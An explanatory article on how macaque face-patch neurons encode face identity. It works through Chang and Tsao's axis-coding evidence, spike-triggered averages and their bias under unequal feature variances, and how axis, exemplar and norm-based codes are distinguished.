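# Axis coding of face identity in macaque face patches

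## Face patches and the rival accounts of how they encode identity

Axis coding is an account of how neurons in the macaque visual system represent face identity. On this account, each neuron fires roughly in proportion to the face's position along one direction in a space of facial features, so a few hundred neurons together are enough to determine the face's position in that space. The evidence comes from the face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe in which most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, set out the account in full. Until then, many researchers had expected the most advanced face cells to represent particular individuals or to signal how far a face departs from the average. Later work compared the same kind of neuron with units in artificial networks and made the stronger claim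 that a single neuron can track a single meaningful property of the face.

### What a recording measures

To record from a single neuron, an experimenter lowers a thin electrode until its tip sits beside the cell. The electrode picks up the brief electrical pulse, called a spike, that the cell produces each time it fires. The monkey looks at an image for a fraction of a second, and the experimenter counts the spikes in a fixed window afterwards and averages over several showings. Chang and Tsao used a window from 50 to 300 milliseconds after the image appeared, since signals take time to travel from the eye to the temporal lobe. This gives one firing rate per cell for each image. It discards the exact timing of the spikes, but for faces the loss is probably modest. Rolls (2007), in *The representation of information about faces in the temporal and frontal lobes*, reviewed evidence that each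 neuron carries independent information in its firing rate and that the relative timing of different neurons adds little.

Much of the argument about face coding concerns the shape of tuning curves. A cell's tuning is how its firing rate depends on some property of the image, and a tuning curve plots that relationship. If the property is the distance between the eyes, a hump means the cell fires most at some intermediate distance, a ramp means its rate rises or falls across the whole range, and a flat line means the distance does not affect its rate.

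For a long time the difficulty was finding enough face cells to study. Physiologists had met them in the temporal lobe since the early 1980s, but scattered, and in no region did they make up more than 20 to 30 percent of the cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) changed that. It measures blood flow, which rises where neurons are active, and it does so at a scale of about a cubic millimetre. That is far too coarse to show what any one neuron does, but good enough to show where to put the electrode. The monkey lies in the scanner and views faces and other objects, and the experimenter looks for places where faces draw more blood. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, recorded from the largest such place in two monkeys. Of the cells there that responded to images at all, 97 percent were face-selective by the usual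 criterion of a two-to-one difference between faces and objects. (The figure includes a small share of cells that faces suppressed.)

Most of the studies described here pooled cells recorded at different times and treated them as if they had fired together. That limitation is now easing. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a silicon probe that is long enough for a monkey's brain and records from 384 channels at once.

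### From the middle patches to AM

Scans show about six face patches in each hemisphere, in similar places from one animal to the next. They are named for their positions. The most relevant here are the middle lateral and middle fundus patches (ML and MF, usually written ML/MF because they behave so alike), the anterior lateral patch (AL) and the anterior medial patch (AM), which lies furthest forward. The patches form a connected system. *The Macaque Face Patch System* (Tsao, 2014) describes experiments in which electrically stimulating one patch inside the scanner activated the other patches but not the cortex around them.

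Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, showed monkeys photographs of 25 people, each in eight head orientations. A cell in ML/MF typically responded only to some orientations, such as left profiles. Many AL cells responded to both profiles, a mirror symmetry intermediate between the orientation-specific responses in ML/MF and the more general ones in AM. Among AL cells that fired at least twice as strongly to a full profile as to a frontal face, the response to the less effective profile was on average 92 percent of the response to the other. In AM, head orientation mattered little, and population activity was more alike for one person seen from two angles than for two people seen from the same angle. The share of cells whose firing rate varied with the person shown rose from 19 percent in ML/MF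 to 45 percent in AL and 73 percent in AM.

Response times follow the same order. Cells in ML/MF began to respond after 88 milliseconds on average, in AL after 104 and in AM after 124. If AM received its input mainly and directly from ML/MF, it should start responding at about the same time as AL, so Freiwald and Tsao thought a relay through AL was the simplest explanation. They did not think the system was purely a one-way chain, because the part of the AM response that distinguishes people regardless of view kept building after the overall response had peaked. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI* (2022) used drugs to inactivate patches and found that the network also has parallel pathways, which further qualifies the hierarchy. Still, AM is the best patch for studying identity, because its responses distinguish people most clearly and vary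 least with view.

### Faces as points in a space

An idea from psychology ties these recordings to a theory. In *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*, Valentine (1991) proposed treating each face as a point in a multidimensional space whose dimensions are whatever properties tell faces apart.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let the first be the distance between the eyes and the second the width of the face, both counted in steps from the average, so that the average face sits at (0, 0). A face with eyes two steps further apart than average and an outline one step wider is the point (2, 1). Now take a direction in this space, say w = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The dot product of the face with this direction multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

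(2 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.6) = 2.2

This is the face's projection onto w, or how far the face lies along that direction. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second for the average face and adds 5 for each unit of projection. It will fire at 10 + 5 × 2.2 = 21 spikes per second for our face. For the face at (−1, −1), the projection is −1.4, so the rate drops to 3.

Many faces share the projection 2.2. One is the point (0.8, 2.6), since 0.8 × 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.6 = 2.2. Its eyes are closer together and its outline is much wider than the first face's, so it would look like somebody else, but the cell still fires at 21. The step from the first face to the second runs at right angles to w. In two dimensions only one line does this, but in 50 dimensions there are 49 independent directions at right angles to w, which together span the cell's null space.

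### Three codes

The cell just described uses an axis code, in which no particular face has a special role. Its firing rate rises linearly as a face moves along w and stays constant as the face moves at right angles to w (in the null space), however much the face's appearance changes. Real cells may respond nonlinearly, for example because a firing rate cannot fall below zero, but the nonlinearity depends only on the projection onto w, so the rate is still constant across the null space.

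Under an exemplar code, each cell fires most to one face, and its firing rate falls with distance from that face in every direction of face space. Along any straight line through that face, the rate rises to a peak and then falls. Of the three codes, this is the closest to the everyday idea of a grandmother cell, and a face is recognized by which cell fires most.

In a norm-based code, a cell's firing rate depends on how far a face is from the average face and in which direction. Typically, the cell fires least at the average and more as a face moves away from it in the cell's preferred direction. This code is easily confused with the axis code because a projection onto w also equals the distance from the average multiplied by the cosine of the angle to w. The two codes differ at the average face, where a norm-based cell has its lowest rate (or, in some reports, its highest) and an axis cell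 has an intermediate rate. They also differ when a face moves at right angles to the preferred direction, which increases both its distance from the average and its angle to that direction. The effects of these two changes cancel exactly only if the rate follows the cosine of the angle, as in the axis code. If the cell is more sharply tuned to direction, its rate falls.

Exemplar-based and norm-based coding were hard to distinguish from behaviour alone. Valentine set out both versions and noted that they made similar predictions. For example, people recognise a caricature, which exaggerates the ways a face departs from the average, better than an anticaricature, which shrinks them. Rhodes and colleagues, in *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes*, say that norm-based coding readily explains this, but that a model without a norm might do as well. If faces crowd together near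 the middle of the space and thin out towards the edges, a caricature has fewer neighbours to be confused with.

Recordings at first seemed to favour norm-based coding. Giese and Leopold (2005) compared an example-based model and a norm-referenced model with data from monkey inferotemporal cortex, the large region that contains the face patches, and found the norm-referenced model more compatible with the data. In *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Leopold, Bondar and Giese (2006) argued for norm-based coding using recordings from single neurons.

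### Ramps in the middle patch, specialists in AM

Recordings in the middle patch gave different results. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, used cartoon faces, which drove the cells about 83 percent as well as photographs did. The advantage of a cartoon is that a short list of numbers specifies it completely. These cartoons had 19, including the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the ratio of the face's height to its width. Each could take 11 values, and all 19 changed randomly and independently every 117 milliseconds during recording.

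Nine in ten of the 272 cells were tuned to at least one feature, and those cells were tuned to 2.8 features on average. No cell was tuned to every feature. Surprisingly, most tuning curves (62 percent) peaked at one end of the feature's range, and two thirds of these had their minimum at the opposite end. The ranges were extreme, with the eyes going from almost merging in the middle of the face to touching its edges. Few curves had their minimum at the average value, which counts against a norm-based code in this patch. Freiwald and colleagues noted the contrast with the earlier norm-based results, which came from cells further forward that responded to faces but were not necessarily selective for them. They concluded that cells in the middle patch "encode axes and not individual faces", and Tsao later likened them to rulers.

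This was good evidence for ramp-shaped tuning, but not yet for an axis code in the full sense. An exemplar cell that responds most to a very unusual face would also show ramps, because its peak would lie beyond the range of faces an experiment can cover. The two codes differ in whether the response is flat at right angles to the ramp, which the 2009 experiment did not test. It did test how cells combine two features, and multiplying the separate tuning curves predicted the joint response about as well as adding them, as a dot product does. The predictions correlated with the measured response at 0.89 and 0.88, respectively. Changing one feature also altered the firing rate about twice as much when the rest of the cartoon face was present as when the part was shown alone.

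AM was harder to fit into this scheme. In 2010, Freiwald and Tsao found some cells there, and only there, that responded to very few people. Two of their example cells did not respond to any picture in a set of 128 faces, bodies and objects, but fired strongly to just two of the 25 people in the second set, from almost every angle except behind. The obvious comparison was with the "Jennifer Aniston" cells that Quiroga and colleagues had reported in the human hippocampus in 2005, which respond to pictures of one person and to that person's written name. On this reading, the middle patches measure features, and AM uses those measurements to identify individuals.

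This interpretation was natural, but the data also allowed another. A cell that follows an axis and fires only above a high threshold will also respond to just the few people whose faces have large enough projections onto that axis, and those people need not look alike. AM cells with broad responses, not only the specialists, also carried information about identity across views. By 2014 Tsao was asking whether ramp-shaped tuning would also appear for realistic faces, and whether simple linear regression could recover a face's identity from the cells' activity.

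### Following an axis and following a feature

Axis coding does not specify which axis a cell follows. The cell with w = (0.8, 0.6) responds to a mix of eye distance and face width, while a cell with w = (1, 0) responds only to eye distance. Both count as axis coding because they compute a dot product and have a flat null space. Only the second is also axis-aligned, meaning that its direction coincides with a single feature. Axis alignment is therefore a further claim, and evidence for axis coding does not by itself support it.

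Unlike axis coding, alignment also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the two-feature space is rotated so that w becomes a coordinate axis, the mixed cell becomes a pure one, although the cell itself hasn't changed. The 2009 cells mixed about three cartoon parameters each, but an experimenter chose those parameters because they are easy to draw and name. A cell that responds to three of them might be responding to one natural factor that changes all three together. Chang and Tsao counted 6.1 dimensions per cell in a 50-dimensional space derived from the statistics of photographs, where most dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The claim that a neuron carries one meaningful factor therefore requires a reason, independent of the neuron, to treat that factor as a unit.

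Being able to decode a face from the cells does not settle the matter either. Suppose a second mixed cell has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). For the face at (2, 1), the two projections are 2.2 and −0.4, and a weighted sum recovers the eye distance: 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.6 × (−0.4) = 2. Another weighted sum gives the width. Two aligned cells would give the eye distance and width directly. Because a linear decoder's weights can be adjusted to suit either pair, it does equally well with both as long as noise affects them equally.

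## How faces become coordinates and how a cell's preferred axis is measured

Experimenters draw cartoon faces from lists of numbers that serve as coordinates, but photographs have no such lists. To test whether face cells also follow axes when faces look realistic, Chang and Tsao needed to convert photographs into a manageable set of coordinates and convert any set of coordinates back into a face image. They used the active appearance model, a computer vision method that describes a face by its shape and its appearance. Shape is the positions of a set of landmarks on the face. Appearance is the image after software has moved those landmarks to standard positions.

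### From photographs to 50 numbers

Chang and Tsao used frontal photographs of 200 people from an online database, one per person. On each photograph, they marked 58 landmarks by hand, covering the outline of the face and the features inside it. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, so the shape of a face is a list of 116 numbers. They normalized the mean and spread of these positions to remove differences in where the face sits in the picture and how large it is, then averaged the 200 lists into a template.

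Next they warped every photograph, stretching it until landmarks such as the eyes, mouth and chin matched the template. The warped faces all have the same shape and differ only in their pattern of light and dark, which depends on features such as hair colour, eyebrows and skin. Chang and Tsao equalized the overall brightness and contrast of the warped images and wrote each one as a list of 17,304 pixel intensities.

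The warp is necessary because comparing faces pixel by pixel makes sense only if each pixel falls on the same part of every face. In two unaligned photographs, the pixel at the corner of one person's eye may fall on the other person's cheek, so averaging the photographs can produce a blurred image with two sets of eyes.

Neither list is practical to use directly. Seventeen thousand coordinates are too many to test on one cell, and neighbouring pixels carry mostly the same information. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens such lists by finding the direction along which the 200 faces differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A face's coordinate on each component is its projection onto that direction. Chang and Tsao ran PCA separately on the landmark positions and the warped pixels and kept the first 25 components of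 each, which gave them a face space with 50 dimensions, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance.

The components don't correspond to the features people name when they describe a face. The first shape component, for example, changes the hairline, face width and eye height all at once, because these varied together among the 200 people.

Chang and Tsao turned coordinates back into a picture by starting with the average face, adding the appearance components in the amounts given by the coordinates, and then shifting the landmarks by the shape components. When they did this for the original 200 people, the results strongly resembled the photographs, so fifty numbers keep much of what makes those faces look different from one another.

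### Two thousand invented faces

Chang and Tsao showed the monkeys 2,000 new faces drawn at random from the space, rather than the 200 photographs. They took each of the 50 coordinates from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is roughly how the real faces were distributed along each component. They then removed any remaining correlations between coordinates. Among real people, shape and appearance are probably correlated to some extent (men and women differ in both, for instance), so a cell that responds to only one would seem to respond to both.

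Landmark positions and pixel intensities have no common unit, so Chang and Tsao multiplied all the shape coordinates by one constant and all the appearance coordinates by another. They chose the constants so that each set had a total variance of 0.5, which makes the squared length of a face vector average 1. All 200 real faces had lengths below 2, and a face of length 2 looks quite extreme. Within each set, the coordinates kept the relative variances they have among real faces. Since PCA sorts components by variance, the first shape component varies more than the second, and a good deal more than the last. These differences in variance affect the measurement of a cell's axis.

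The recordings came from two monkeys that sat with their heads fixed and looked at a small spot in return for juice. A cell qualified for the main experiment if it met the usual two-to-one criterion for face selectivity when tested with 16 faces and 80 other objects. Each invented face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by 150 milliseconds of grey, so one pass through the set took ten minutes. Each face appeared three to five times for every cell recorded. The experiment included 205 cells, 106 in ML/MF (51 from one monkey and 55 from the other) and 99 in AM (64 and 35).

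All the faces were human and had neutral expressions. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, call them "humanoid face images" and dispute the claim, made in much of the press coverage, that the experiment cracked the code for recognizing individuals. Chang and Tsao expected monkey faces and emotional expressions to add further axes. The 50 dimensions are best understood as describing how the faces of one set of people differ when they look straight at a camera.

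### The spike-triggered average

Each cell now has 2,000 firing rates, one for each of 2,000 points in the space, and the task is to find the direction along which the rate changes most. Chang and Tsao used the spike-triggered average, or STA. It weights every face by the number of spikes that the face evoked and takes the average:

STA = [r(1)s(1) + r(2)s(2) + … + r(N)s(N)] / [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)]

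Here s(n) is the list of 50 coordinates of the nth face and r(n) is the cell's spike count for it. If the cell's firing doesn't depend on which face is on the screen, high and low counts are scattered evenly through the space, and the weighted average (the STA) stays close to the average face, at the origin. If the cell fires more for wide faces, those faces get more weight and the STA moves toward them. The STA is a point in face space, so one can also draw it as a face.

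Physiologists have mostly applied this method to cells in the retina, the early visual areas and the auditory system, often with random flickering pixels as the stimulus. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues explain in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that the coordinates can be any fixed set of features, not just pixels, provided that the cell responds well to random combinations of them. However, the analysis describes the cell only within the chosen space. If a face cell also responds to a smile or to the direction of gaze, an STA computed from neutral frontal faces won't show it.

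The method also needs many spikes. For cells in the primary visual cortex, Schwartz and colleagues suggest at least 100 spikes per dimension as a rule of thumb, which would mean 5,000 for this face space. A cell that averages one spike per presentation would produce between 6,000 and 10,000 over three to five passes. AM cells that respond to very few faces would produce fewer spikes, so their estimated axes are probably noisier.

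The usual model behind the STA is an axis code with a nonlinearity. The nonlinearity can have almost any form, but Schwartz and colleagues list two conditions for the STA to find the right direction. One is that the average stimulus that triggers spikes must differ from the average of all stimuli shown. This condition fails for a cell that fires least at the average face and equally strongly for opposite departures from it, which is the purest form of the V-shaped tuning in some norm-based accounts. Faces on opposite sides cancel, so the STA is zero and misses the cell's preferred direction, however strongly the cell is tuned.

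The other condition is that the stimuli must be spherically symmetric, meaning that any two faces whose feature vectors have the same length are equally likely to appear. In *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) explain that in practice the features must be uncorrelated, Gaussian and equal in variance. The features of Chang and Tsao's faces were uncorrelated and Gaussian, but their variances were not equal.

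### How unequal variances tilt the estimate

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose face space has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and that a cell weights them equally, so that w = (1, 1). Its firing rate is 10 plus the first coordinate plus the second. Four faces are enough to give the features these variances:

| Face | Spikes | Face × spikes |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 13 | (26, 13) |
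| (2, −1) | 11 | (22, −11) |
| (−2, 1) | 9 | (−18, 9) |
| (−2, −1) | 7 | (−14, −7) |
| Sum | 40 | (16, 4) |

The STA is (16, 4) / 40 = (0.4, 0.1), which points 14 degrees from the first feature's axis. The cell's real direction lies at 45 degrees, so the estimate is about 31 degrees off. This example has no noise, so collecting more data would not help. The first feature counts too heavily because its larger swings cause larger changes in firing rate, and the STA then averages those same large values, so the two effects multiply.

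The general result takes only a few lines. Let the faces be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C, a table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. The cell computes the projection u = w·s and fires at a rate g(u), where g is its nonlinearity. Now split every face into a part that u predicts and a remainder e:

s = bu + e, where b = Cw / (wᵀCw)

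The denominator wᵀCw is the variance of u, and this choice of b makes e uncorrelated with u. For Gaussian variables, being uncorrelated is the same as being independent, so e has no connection with the firing rate and averages to zero even after weighting by spikes. That leaves

STA = b × E[u g(u)] / E[g(u)]

where E stands for the average over all faces. The fraction is a single number. It can stretch the STA, shrink it or flip its sign, but cannot turn it, so the STA lies along b, which means along Cw. Bussgang proved the underlying theorem in 1952, and *Spike-Triggered Descent* (2020) gives it as the reason why the method calls for Gaussian input.

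When the features are uncorrelated, each entry of Cw is a weight multiplied by that feature's variance. In the example, this gives (1 × 4, 1 × 1) = (4, 1). If all the variances are equal, Cw points the same way as w and the STA gives the right axis. The STA is also right for a cell that follows only one component, because multiplying a single nonzero weight changes only the vector's length. Otherwise the estimate is biased towards the features that vary most.

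Dividing each entry of the STA by the variance of its feature corrects the direction, turning (0.4, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.1). If the features are correlated, the STA is multiplied by the inverse of C instead. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the same correction as a change of units, in which one transforms the stimuli until they are spherical, computes the STA, and transforms the result back. According to *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), the corrected average is equivalent to an ordinary linear regression between stimulus and spikes. Later work on face cells has used regression. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* defines a cell's preferred axis by the coefficients c in r = c·f + c₀, where r is the response, f the list of shape and appearance features and c₀ a constant.

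With Gaussian stimuli, the corrected STA finds the axis whether or not the cell is linear, as *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* points out. This is not guaranteed for other stimuli. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek show in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that correlation-based estimates can miss the right direction for natural stimuli even when the cell depends on only one projection. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with a single oblique axis and an S-shaped nonlinearity. The STA was biased towards the axis of a single feature when only one feature at a time differed from zero, and towards a corner of the space when each feature was spread evenly between two limits. Drawing faces from a Gaussian was therefore a sound decision, because the error it left can be corrected using the variances.

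Chang and Tsao's formula for the STA includes no such correction, and they scaled the features only by the two overall constants. Their STAs must therefore lean towards the early components, and the faces drawn from them exaggerate those components. The lean can also make a cell that mixes many components appear to depend more on a few leading ones than it does. Directions at right angles to the STA are also not exactly the directions that a cell ignores. In the example, (1, −4) is at right angles to (4, 1), yet one step along it changes the cell's projection by 1 − 4 = −3. The size of the error in the published axes depends on the cell and on how steeply the variances fall from one component to the next. Several of the main findings, however, do not depend on the exact angle of the axes.

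### Ramps, and about six dimensions per cell

Chang and Tsao measured the shape of the tuning by sorting the faces by their position along each cell's STA and averaging the responses at each position. The typical curve was a ramp in both ML/MF and AM, and cells also showed ramps along single components. The cartoon experiments had already shown ramps in the middle patches. Chang and Tsao found them with realistic faces, and also in AM, where some cells had looked like detectors of individual people.

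Firing is bound to rise somewhat along the STA, since the STA by construction points towards the faces that evoked more spikes. The continued rise to the edge of the tested range, with no peak inside it, is more informative.

As with the cartoons, though, ramps do not rule out an exemplar code, and in 50 dimensions the preferred face need not even be unusual. Suppose the total variance of 1 were spread evenly over them. Each coordinate would then have a standard deviation of √(1/50), or 0.14, and 98 percent of the faces would have projections between −0.33 and 0.33 onto any given direction. A typical face, however, has a length of about 1. A cell tuned to one quite ordinary face would therefore have its peak about three times as far out along its own direction as almost any of the stimuli reach, and it too would show a ramp. (The variance was not evenly spread, so the real gap is smaller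 for many faces.)

Chang and Tsao also counted how many of the 50 components affected each cell. For each component, they divided the faces into 16 bins, averaged the cell's response in each bin and measured how much the 16 averages varied. They then repeated the calculation a thousand times, each time shifting the spike record by a random interval to break the link between spikes and faces. A component counted as significant if the real variation exceeded the variation in at least 990 of the shifted versions. By this test, each cell had an average of 6.1 significant components, with a standard deviation of 3.8 and a range of 0 to 17.

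A cell's preferred axis is a direction in face space that usually combines several of the 50 dimensions, but press reports could easily lead a reader to conclude that each cell encodes only one. Olena, in *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, wrote that each neuron responds to "a particular aspect of faces", which is correct if "aspect" means a direction in face space. The Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) gave the distance between the eyes as an example of what the neurons encode.

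The figure of 6.1 is approximate. Testing 50 components at a threshold of 0.01 will produce about 0.5 false positives per cell. The test can also easily miss a component with low variance, because such a component barely changes the firing rate even when the cell gives it a substantial weight. These misses probably outnumber the false positives, so the true number of components with nonzero weights is likely higher. The tilt of the STA does not affect the count, since Chang and Tsao tested each component separately and the components were uncorrelated.

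A mixture of six components may also be simpler than it sounds. Most components alter several parts of the face at once, so it would take several of them to describe a cell that responds only to the eyes. There is some evidence for such cells. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between individuals in realistic pictures of macaques. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch were tuned mainly to local features, with little sensitivity to combinations.

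### Shape in the middle patches, appearance in AM

The two halves of the face space allow a comparison between patches. Chang and Tsao took the length S of the shape half of each cell's STA and the length A of the appearance half, and computed a shape preference index:

(S − A) / (S + A)

The index is 1 for a cell that follows shape alone and −1 for one that follows appearance alone. A cell whose shape half is twice as long as its appearance half scores 0.33. Most ML/MF cells had positive scores and most AM cells had negative ones, and the patch averages differed by far more than chance would predict (p = 10⁻²⁵). When the index was computed separately from two random halves of the faces, the cells ranked in nearly the same order (correlation 0.89).

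Unequal variances distort the index for a single cell, but they can't explain the difference between patches, because cells in both patches saw the same faces. Two axis cells with the same weights would have STAs pointing the same way in either patch, so if the STAs differ systematically between patches, the weights must differ too.

This division explains what was already known about the two patches. When a head turns slightly, the landmarks move but hair and skin look much the same. Cells tuned to shape should therefore change their firing with the view, as ML/MF cells do, and cells tuned to appearance should change less, as AM cells do. Chang and Tsao concluded more broadly that because the shape components cover many changes besides small turns of the head, a cell that responds little to them tolerates those changes as well. People can similarly still recognize a face in a badly stretched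 picture.

AM cells may prefer appearance because identifying people across views requires it. Chang and Tsao trained a convolutional neural network, which processes images through layers of repeated filters, to identify 500 people from nine views and at nine positions in the image. They gave it no landmarks and no information about shape and appearance, but the units in its final layer still strongly preferred appearance, as AM cells do. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* later rebuilt the 50-dimensional space, applied the same index to network units among other tests, and reached the conclusion in its title. Training on identity may therefore account for the preference in AM, but the preference in the middle patches seems to need another explanation.

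### The same axis in profile

Freiwald and Tsao had shown in 2010 that AM responses to a person change little when the head turns, but not which facial features determine a cell's response to a face seen from the side. To find out, Chang and Tsao built a second 50-dimensional space from full-profile photographs of the same 200 people.

PCA on profiles produces its own components, and the first of these may be unrelated to the first frontal one. Because the same people appear in both sets, Chang and Tsao could use linear regression to predict each profile coordinate from a person's frontal coordinates, separately for shape and appearance. They then relabelled every profile face with the corresponding frontal coordinates. The profile face labelled (1, 0, 0, …) is therefore the best linear guess at how the person whose frontal face is (1, 0, 0, …) looks from the side.

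They recorded from 46 AM cells while showing profile faces from this space, mixed at random with the 2,000 frontal ones, and computed an STA for each view. The two STAs were highly correlated across cells on the appearance components, so a cell with a large positive value on the first appearance component for frontal faces tended to have one for profiles too. The cells' responses also ramped along their profile axes. Chang and Tsao concluded that AM cells project frontal and profile faces onto corresponding appearance axes.

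This comparison largely avoids the variance problem because, on any one component, every cell's STA contains the same variance as a factor, and multiplying all the values by a constant doesn't change a correlation. Chang and Tsao also correlated each cell's frontal and profile STAs across all 50 components, and found closer agreement in cells that preferred appearance. Variance affects this second measure more, because the high-variance components influence it most. Still, both results fit the idea that AM cells tolerate a turn of the head because they rely on features that look similar from the front and from the side.

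## Testing projection against exemplar and norm-based codes

A ramp along the STA fits both an axis code and an exemplar code, so telling them apart requires measuring a cell's responses to faces that vary at right angles to the STA. An axis cell's tuning curve is flat in that direction. An exemplar cell's curve peaks where the face is closest to the exemplar. A norm-based cell's curve dips where the face is closest to the average, because the cell's response grows with distance from the average. Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* sketches several hypothetical cells with a ramp along one axis, only one of which is flat along the other.

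### The codes as formulas

Let s be the list of a face's coordinates, with the average face at the origin, and let |s| be its length. An axis cell has a direction w and a nonlinearity g, and its firing rate r is

r = g(w·s)

An exemplar cell has a preferred face e, and its rate depends only on how far s is from that face:

r = h(|s − e|)

Here h is highest at a distance of zero and falls from there.

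For the norm-based code, Giese and Leopold (2005), in *Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces*, multiplied two terms. One is the distance from the average face, and the other depends on the angle θ between the face and the cell's preferred direction n, which has length 1:

r = C|s| × [(1 + cos θ)/2]^ν

C is a constant, and a larger ν makes the cell more selective for direction. Values of ν between 1 and 1.5 gave reasonable fits to their recordings. When ν is 1 the formula becomes much simpler, because |s| cos θ is the projection n·s:

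r = (C/2)(|s| + n·s)

This norm-based cell responds like an axis cell with an added term that grows with distance from the average in every direction. The two terms add on the side of the average that n points to. On the opposite side they cancel, and the rate stays at its minimum. At right angles to n only the distance term remains, which produces the trough. Axis coding and this form of norm-based coding therefore differ in whether cells have a distance term and how strong it is.

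### A distant exemplar behaves like an axis

The exemplar code also contains a projection. Multiplying out the squared distance between a face and the exemplar gives

|s − e|² = |s|² − 2(e·s) + |e|²

The last term is the same for every face, and the middle term is a projection onto the exemplar's direction. Only |s|² keeps the cell from being an axis cell. If the exemplar has length L and lies in direction w, the middle term is −2L(w·s). It grows with L, while |s|² does not, so for a distant exemplar the projection dominates. Taking the square root gives, for large L,

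|s − e| ≈ L − w·s + d²/(2L)

where d is how far the face lies to the side of the line that runs from the average through the exemplar. As L grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the distance becomes a constant minus the projection. Ripples on a pond behave in a similar way: near the stone they are visibly circles, but far away they pass as straight lines.

For a face that starts at the average and steps 0.67 to the side, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new distance to the exemplar as √(L² + 0.67²):

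| Length of the exemplar | Distance after the step | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.204 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.109 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 5.045 | 0.9% |

A typical face has length 1, so a cell that prefers an ordinary face should have a clear hump in its tuning curve. If the exemplar has length 5, the response changes so little that noise in the spike counts would hide the hump.

Norm-based coding is similarly related to exemplars. Giese and Leopold point out that it is mathematically equivalent to coding exaggerated examples, although a brain would need to represent the average face to exaggerate a face.

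No experiment can distinguish an axis cell from an exemplar cell whose exemplar is extremely far away, so experiments can only test exemplars that are plausible as faces. When Chang and Tsao fitted exemplars to their cells, they kept the exemplars' length below 2, which ruled out only faces more extreme than any of the 200 real ones. Without such a limit, the fitting procedure could have pushed exemplars outwards until the exemplar model behaved like the axis model, and the comparison would have meant little.

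### Why the sideways slope is always zero

One test is to sort the 2,000 faces by their position along a direction at right angles to the STA and see whether the firing rate changes. But part of the result follows from the definition of the STA, whatever the cell's tuning.

Call the direction v, and let x(n) = v·s(n) be the position of the nth face along it. Since v is at right angles to the STA,

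v·STA = [r(1)x(1) + … + r(N)x(N)] / [r(1) + … + r(N)] = 0

The sum of all the products r(n)x(n) must then be zero. The slope of the best straight line through the responses is

slope = [mean of r×x − (mean of r)(mean of x)] / variance of x

The faces average to the origin, so the means of x and r×x are both zero. The slope is therefore zero for an axis cell, an exemplar cell, and even randomly generated spikes.

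The four-face example that showed how unequal variances tilt the STA applies here too. The direction (1, −4) is at right angles to that cell's STA. The four faces lie at −2, 6, −6 and 2 along it, and their spike counts were 13, 11, 9 and 7. Multiplying each position by its spike count gives −26, 66, −54 and 14, which add up to zero, even though moving a face by (1, −4) changes this cell's rate by 3.

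In the data used to compute the STA, therefore, only the presence or absence of a bend in the curve is informative, not the absence of a slope. This test is valid even if the STA is tilted away from the cell's axis w. If the faces are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, an axis cell's STA points along Cw. Any direction v orthogonal to the STA satisfies vᵀCw = 0, so a face's position along v is uncorrelated with its projection onto w. Because the faces are Gaussian, the two are also independent, and an axis cell's average response should be flat along v.

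### No hump in the recorded cells

Chang and Tsao looked for a bend in the 99 AM cells. They used only the 25 appearance dimensions, because a cell that ignores shape would be flat along shape dimensions under any code. For each cell they drew 2,000 random directions, made them orthogonal to the STA, kept the 300 along which the faces varied most, and averaged the tuning curves. They then fitted the average with a bell curve on a constant,

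a·exp(−x²/σ²) + c

and divided its height at x = 0.67 by its height at the centre. A ratio of 1 means a flat curve, a lower ratio means a hump, and a higher one means a trough.

The size of the hump that an exemplar cell should have is hard to predict. The 20 percent in the table is for a face that starts at the average, but the faces in the experiment also differed in all the other dimensions. A typical face and an ordinary exemplar, each of length 1, are about 1.4 apart, so a sideways step of 0.67 adds only about 11 percent to that distance. The hump is also sharper for a cell that fires to few faces than for one that fires to many.

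To get a fair standard of comparison, Chang and Tsao simulated an exemplar cell for each recorded cell. Its exemplar was one of the 200 real people, and its rate fell in a straight line with distance. They gave it a threshold and random noise, and adjusted both until the simulated cell was as noisy and as sparse as the recorded one. They measured sparseness as

(mean of R)² / (mean of R²)

where R is the response to each face. A cell that responds equally to all faces scores 1, and a cell that responds equally to 100 of the 2,000 and not at all to the rest scores 0.05.

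They also simulated a more realistic exemplar cell that could recognize its preferred person from different views. It stored 81 pictures of the person, from nine angles and at nine positions, and its response depended on the picture most similar to the face on the screen.

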